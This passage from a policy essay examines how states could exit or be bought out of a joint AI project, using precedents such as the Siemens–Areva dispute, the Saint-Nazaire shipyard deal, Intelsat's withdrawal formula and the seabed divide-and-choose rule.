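The ban on competing was originally due to last 8 to 11 years after Siemens lost joint control. The tribunal cut this to four years, ending in September 2013, according to Siemens (2011). In 2012 the European Commission accepted a limit of three years, covering only the venture's main products and services. It reasoned that Areva already had most of the technical knowledge, but that Siemens could not avoid taking confidential business information into account in its later decisions. A state that had seen a joint project's test results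 could not forget them either, though the results might stop being useful in less than three years.

It is hard to tell how well the €648 million penalty worked as a deterrent, because Fukushima may have mattered more. After the ruling, a Siemens spokesman said the company would review its plans with Rosatom, but he also mentioned events in Japan and the economy (The Financial Express' *Siemens to review mooted project with Rosatom* (2011)). Later that year Siemens announced that it was leaving the nuclear market altogether, as Nuclear Engineering International reports.

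The case is still the best evidence that a put option can work when a state controls the buyer. Areva paid for the share even though it was already in a dispute with the seller. But both were companies that had agreed to arbitration, and each had about 8,000 employees in the other's country, so ignoring the tribunal would have hurt either of them. A joint AI project could depend less on a tribunal by placing 40% of the price, or $20 billion for a share worth $50 billion, with a neutral bank until the ban on competing expired. It would then not have to recover that money from a government that had already received it.

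### The Saint-Nazaire shipyard

France and Italy designed a different kind of exit for the shipyard at Saint-Nazaire, which builds cruise ships and large naval vessels. In July 2017 France temporarily nationalised the yard, then called STX France. This cancelled a deal to sell 55% of it to the Italian shipbuilder Fincantieri and another Italian investor, as DW's *France, Italy announce shipyard deal* (2017) reports. The move angered Italy, and the two governments reached a compromise that September.

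Fincantieri, which the Italian state controls, would buy 50% of the yard for about €60 million. The French state would lend it another 1% for 12 years, giving Fincantieri a majority. If France took back the 1%, Fincantieri would have the option to sell its 50%, according to Italian government sources quoted by ANSA (2017).

The loan made Italian control conditional. According to the French armed forces ministry's reply in the Assemblée nationale's *Intérêts partisans de Naval Group dans l'activité militaire de STX*, Fincantieri had to preserve the site, its jobs and its local suppliers, protect the site's intellectual property and know-how, leave it commercially independent and respect France's military interests. France could end the loan at any time if it judged that Fincantieri had broken these promises.

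This arrangement would have let France remove a majority owner without first buying it out. Fincantieri's right to sell would have discouraged France from doing so without good reason, assuming France had to be the buyer. Neither right was used. The buyer and seller signed the contract in February 2018, but the sale needed approval from competition authorities. France's authority asked the European Commission to examine it, and Germany's joined the request.

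The European Commission concluded in *Case M.9162* (2019) that Fincantieri would have sole control of Chantiers de l'Atlantique, because it would have a casting vote on the board and France's vetoes were limited. It also noted that the sale would join two of the only three companies that built cruise ships on a significant scale. The Commission opened an in-depth review in October 2019 and had still not decided when the pandemic stopped the cruise business, according to Seatrade Cruise. The French Sénat questioned the sale in a report, since no other French yard could build the hull of the next aircraft carrier. The parties extended the contract five times and then let it lapse on 31 January 2021 (Naval News' *France, Italy drop Chantiers de l'Atlantique / Fincantieri Merger Plan* (2021)).

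A joint AI project could copy the loan. If three percentage points of the American 52% were on loan from the other members, those members could recall the three points and reduce the United States to 49% without paying $520 billion. France could easily afford €60 million for half a shipyard, but if the United States could sell the other members its 49% after a recall, they would owe $490 billion and would probably never recall the loan. The loan would therefore work better without a put option for the United States. Even then, a recall would transfer only votes, and half of the computing power would still be on American territory.

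### How Intelsat paid members that left

Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's design, had a routine way of paying members for their shares. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how members invested capital, paid for the satellite service they used and earned a return on their investment. Members' votes depended on their use of the system. The United States began with a 60.1% share in 1964, and permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its vote at 40%.

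Those agreements let a member withdraw on three months' notice. Intelsat then worked out what it owed the member in three steps:

1. It valued its assets, mainly at original cost less depreciation and debts, with an adjustment for returns that members had not yet received or had received in excess.
2. It multiplied the result by the departing member's share.
3. It subtracted what the member still owed, including its part of spending that Intelsat had approved before the member gave notice.

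If the satellites and other assets had cost $1 billion, had depreciated by $400 million and carried $100 million of debt, a member with a 4% share would have received $20 million before the last step. Intelsat could spread the payment over the period in which the other members expected to recover their capital, so a departure did not cause a sudden shortage of money.

Members also used this valuation while they stayed. Their shares changed with their use of the satellites, and members whose shares grew paid those whose shares shrank. A member could be a buyer one year and a seller the next, so it had little reason to push for a valuation that was too high or too low. The proposer in a shotgun clause has a similar incentive to name a fair price, but here the sums were small and nobody had to take over the whole organisation. A joint AI project could adjust its members' shares each year in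 the same way, according to how much computing power each had used.

The formula, cost less depreciation, suited satellites better than it would suit a model. A satellite wears out at a fairly predictable rate, and its cost is a reasonable guide to its value. A $7 billion training run might produce a model worth a hundred times as much, or one that a competitor overtook within a month. The formula would work well for the project's chips and buildings, but the members would need a different one for the model, such as a share of revenue.

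### Money but no weights

In the simplest design for an AI project, a departing state would receive payment for its share and leave the weights with the project. It would give up its part of the encryption key and its shutdown switch, and it would lose access to new models on the day it gave notice. No file would have to cross a border, and the departing state would not need clearance to take over a laboratory. This design would also solve the problem of unequal wealth for small members, because the richer side would pay.

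A put option does not stop the departing state from using what it has already learned or secretly copied. That state would also lose its vote on how the others used the model, so a state that left because it feared the project would have money but less influence over the danger.

The treaty against superintelligence that Scher and colleagues drafted has a stricter exit rule. A state must give 12 months' notice, during which inspectors must certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. A state with large data centres would presumably have to give up or disable many of its chips. The rule protects the states that stay, but offers the departing state no payment. A joint project could combine the two ideas by paying part of the price at once and the rest when inspectors issue the certificate. That would give the departing state a reason to cooperate, although no inspector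 could prove that it had kept no copy of the weights.

New Zealand could obtain such a certificate fairly easily, since it has few advanced chips. The United States would be very unlikely to agree to give up its ability to build frontier models, so this exit would again suit the smaller members best.

Finke recommends a much shorter notice period of four months for a treaty limiting AI training, and would let members leave only when extraordinary events justify it. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took roughly four months, so if a country outside the treaty started building one, the members would have time to respond before it caught up. In a joint project, the remaining members might prefer 12 months, to give them time to find the money for the departing state's final payment and inspect its data centres. That state could stop taking part in decisions after four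 months and be paid after 12.

### A call option on a member that breaks the rules

The members could also have the right to buy the share of a state that broke the treaty, for example by leaking the weights or refusing to admit inspectors. This would let them remove a state that misbehaves but doesn't want to leave, which a put option can't do. Members would also risk losing their own shares if they removed a partner from the list of approved buyers in bad faith.

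A majority might invent a breach to buy a valuable share cheaply. If the penalty were 40%, as it was for Siemens, the other owners could buy a share worth $50 billion for $30 billion. They would gain $20 billion by proving a breach, even if it had done them no harm. The shipyard agreement had a similar weakness, because France would have judged for itself whether Fincantieri had kept its promises.

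Two rules would reduce the buyers' temptation to allege a breach in order to get a discount. An independent tribunal would decide whether a breach had occurred, and the penalty would go to states outside the dispute, such as the countries in good standing in MacAskill's design. The buyers would then pay the full $50 billion, with $30 billion going to the expelled state and $20 billion to the states outside the dispute.

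A call option would give the other states little protection against the host. If the United States broke the rules, they would have the right to buy its share but could not afford it, and even if they could, much of what they bought would be on American territory. The lent votes from the shipyard agreement might protect them better, as might the right to stop contributing money, staff and chip-making equipment.

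### A copy of the weights for every member

If every member already has a copy of the model, a state can leave without anyone having to buy exclusive control. The members would only have to settle accounts for the chips and buildings. No state could cut off another's access to the existing model the way France cut Iran off from Eurodif's uranium.

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes that the United States lead a project with its allies and private companies to train each model at a secure site in the United States. The project could then transfer the weights securely to a licensed company or public agency in each member state, which would adapt the model for local uses and offer access to it over the internet.

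Belfield compares the arrangement to a plant that enriches uranium and sends the fuel to power stations in other countries. Inspectors check that nobody diverts the fuel, and an international AI agency would check that no licensed body copied the weights, passed them on or retrained the model to do something dangerous. The United States would make most decisions after consulting the other states, but they could always withdraw.

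Belfield also suggests that members decide separately whether to fund each new generation of chips and models, which he expects every one or two years. A state could then leave between generations by declining to fund the next one. It would have no claim on a model that did not yet exist, so the members could skip the hardest part of the valuation.

The main drawback of keeping the weights at several sites is the greater risk of theft. If each site had a 5% chance of losing the weights to thieves in a given year, nine independent sites would have a 37% chance of at least one theft. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level needed to stop most criminal groups and disloyal staff. A theft would also endanger states outside the project, which would have had no say.

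A departing member would either lose its licence and have to prove that it had deleted the model, or keep its licence and have to admit inspectors after leaving the project. Keeping the licence seems more practical, because inspectors would be watching a known data centre. The state could agree to inspections in return for the right to keep using the model.

Copies would be worth much less to members with little computing power, and a state that left with a copy would not receive later models. The United States might also refuse to give eight other governments a copy of its most powerful technology. Belfield accepts that it might not want to share access at all.

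### Deletion if no government clears a sale

The members could agree to delete the model if they were deadlocked and no government would approve a buyer. This would happen automatically after a fixed period, unlike deletion at the chooser's demand, so no state could keep the model simply by refusing its partner clearance. Two states that both valued the model would have a strong reason to approve a buyer or go on sharing.

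The rule could reward the state better able to replace the model. Suppose a model is worth 500 to either owner, so a fair buyout would leave each with 250. The host could train a replacement for 150, but its partner has too few chips to do so. If the host blocks the sale and the model is deleted, the host builds a new one and ends up with 350, while the partner ends up with nothing. The host would prefer deletion whenever a replacement cost it less than 250.

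A payment could correct this. If a state that refused clearance had to pay its partner 250 before the deletion, the host would keep only 100 and would do better to let the sale go ahead. The members would need an appraiser to set the payment and a way to collect it from a host that had just refused to cooperate. They would also still have to prove that no copy remained. Deletion therefore makes most sense when neither state could cheaply rebuild the model and both would rather lose it than see the other have it.

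### Dividing what can be divided

The procedure behind the shotgun clause, in which one side divides and the other chooses, already exists in international law. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company or state that wants to explore the international seabed for metals has to apply to the International Seabed Authority. The basic rule works as follows:

1. The applicant proposes an area large enough for two mining operations.
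2. It divides the area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and gives the Authority its survey data.
3. The Authority normally has 45 days to choose one part, which it reserves for its own mining enterprise or for developing countries.
4. The applicant can get a contract for the other part.

The applicant knows the seabed better than the Authority does, so the better-informed side divides it, as Landeo and Spier recommend for shotgun offers. If the applicant secretly made one part worth 70 and the other 30, and the Authority could not tell them apart, the applicant would be equally likely to get either. It would receive 50 on average, the same as from an equal division. The survey data matter because the applicant could gain only by making the poorer part look better.

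Neither side has to pay for the other's half, and neither gets the whole area. Companies sponsored by developing countries have obtained exploration contracts in areas reserved under the rule. But the rule works best for metal-bearing nodules, which lie scattered across wide plains. Some other deposits are harder to divide into two equal parts, so later regulations let the applicant offer a share in a joint venture instead.

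The members of an AI project could divide their chips by the same method. The United States might sort them into 25 lots of equal value, and the other members, with 48% of the equity, would choose 12. Each lot would have to contain only chips that the members could ship or that were already on the territory of the state receiving them. Otherwise the United States could put the most useful chips in lots that its partners could never collect. The members would also have to exempt these shipments from their export controls in advance.

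The members cannot divide the weights this way, because half of the file is useless and a full copy gives each side everything. They could divide the chips and use Belfield's licensed copies, so that both groups left with a working model and the means to run it. This would avoid the purchase price and the single owner, but it would create two frontier projects instead of one. The engineers would choose which project to join, unless their governments stopped them.
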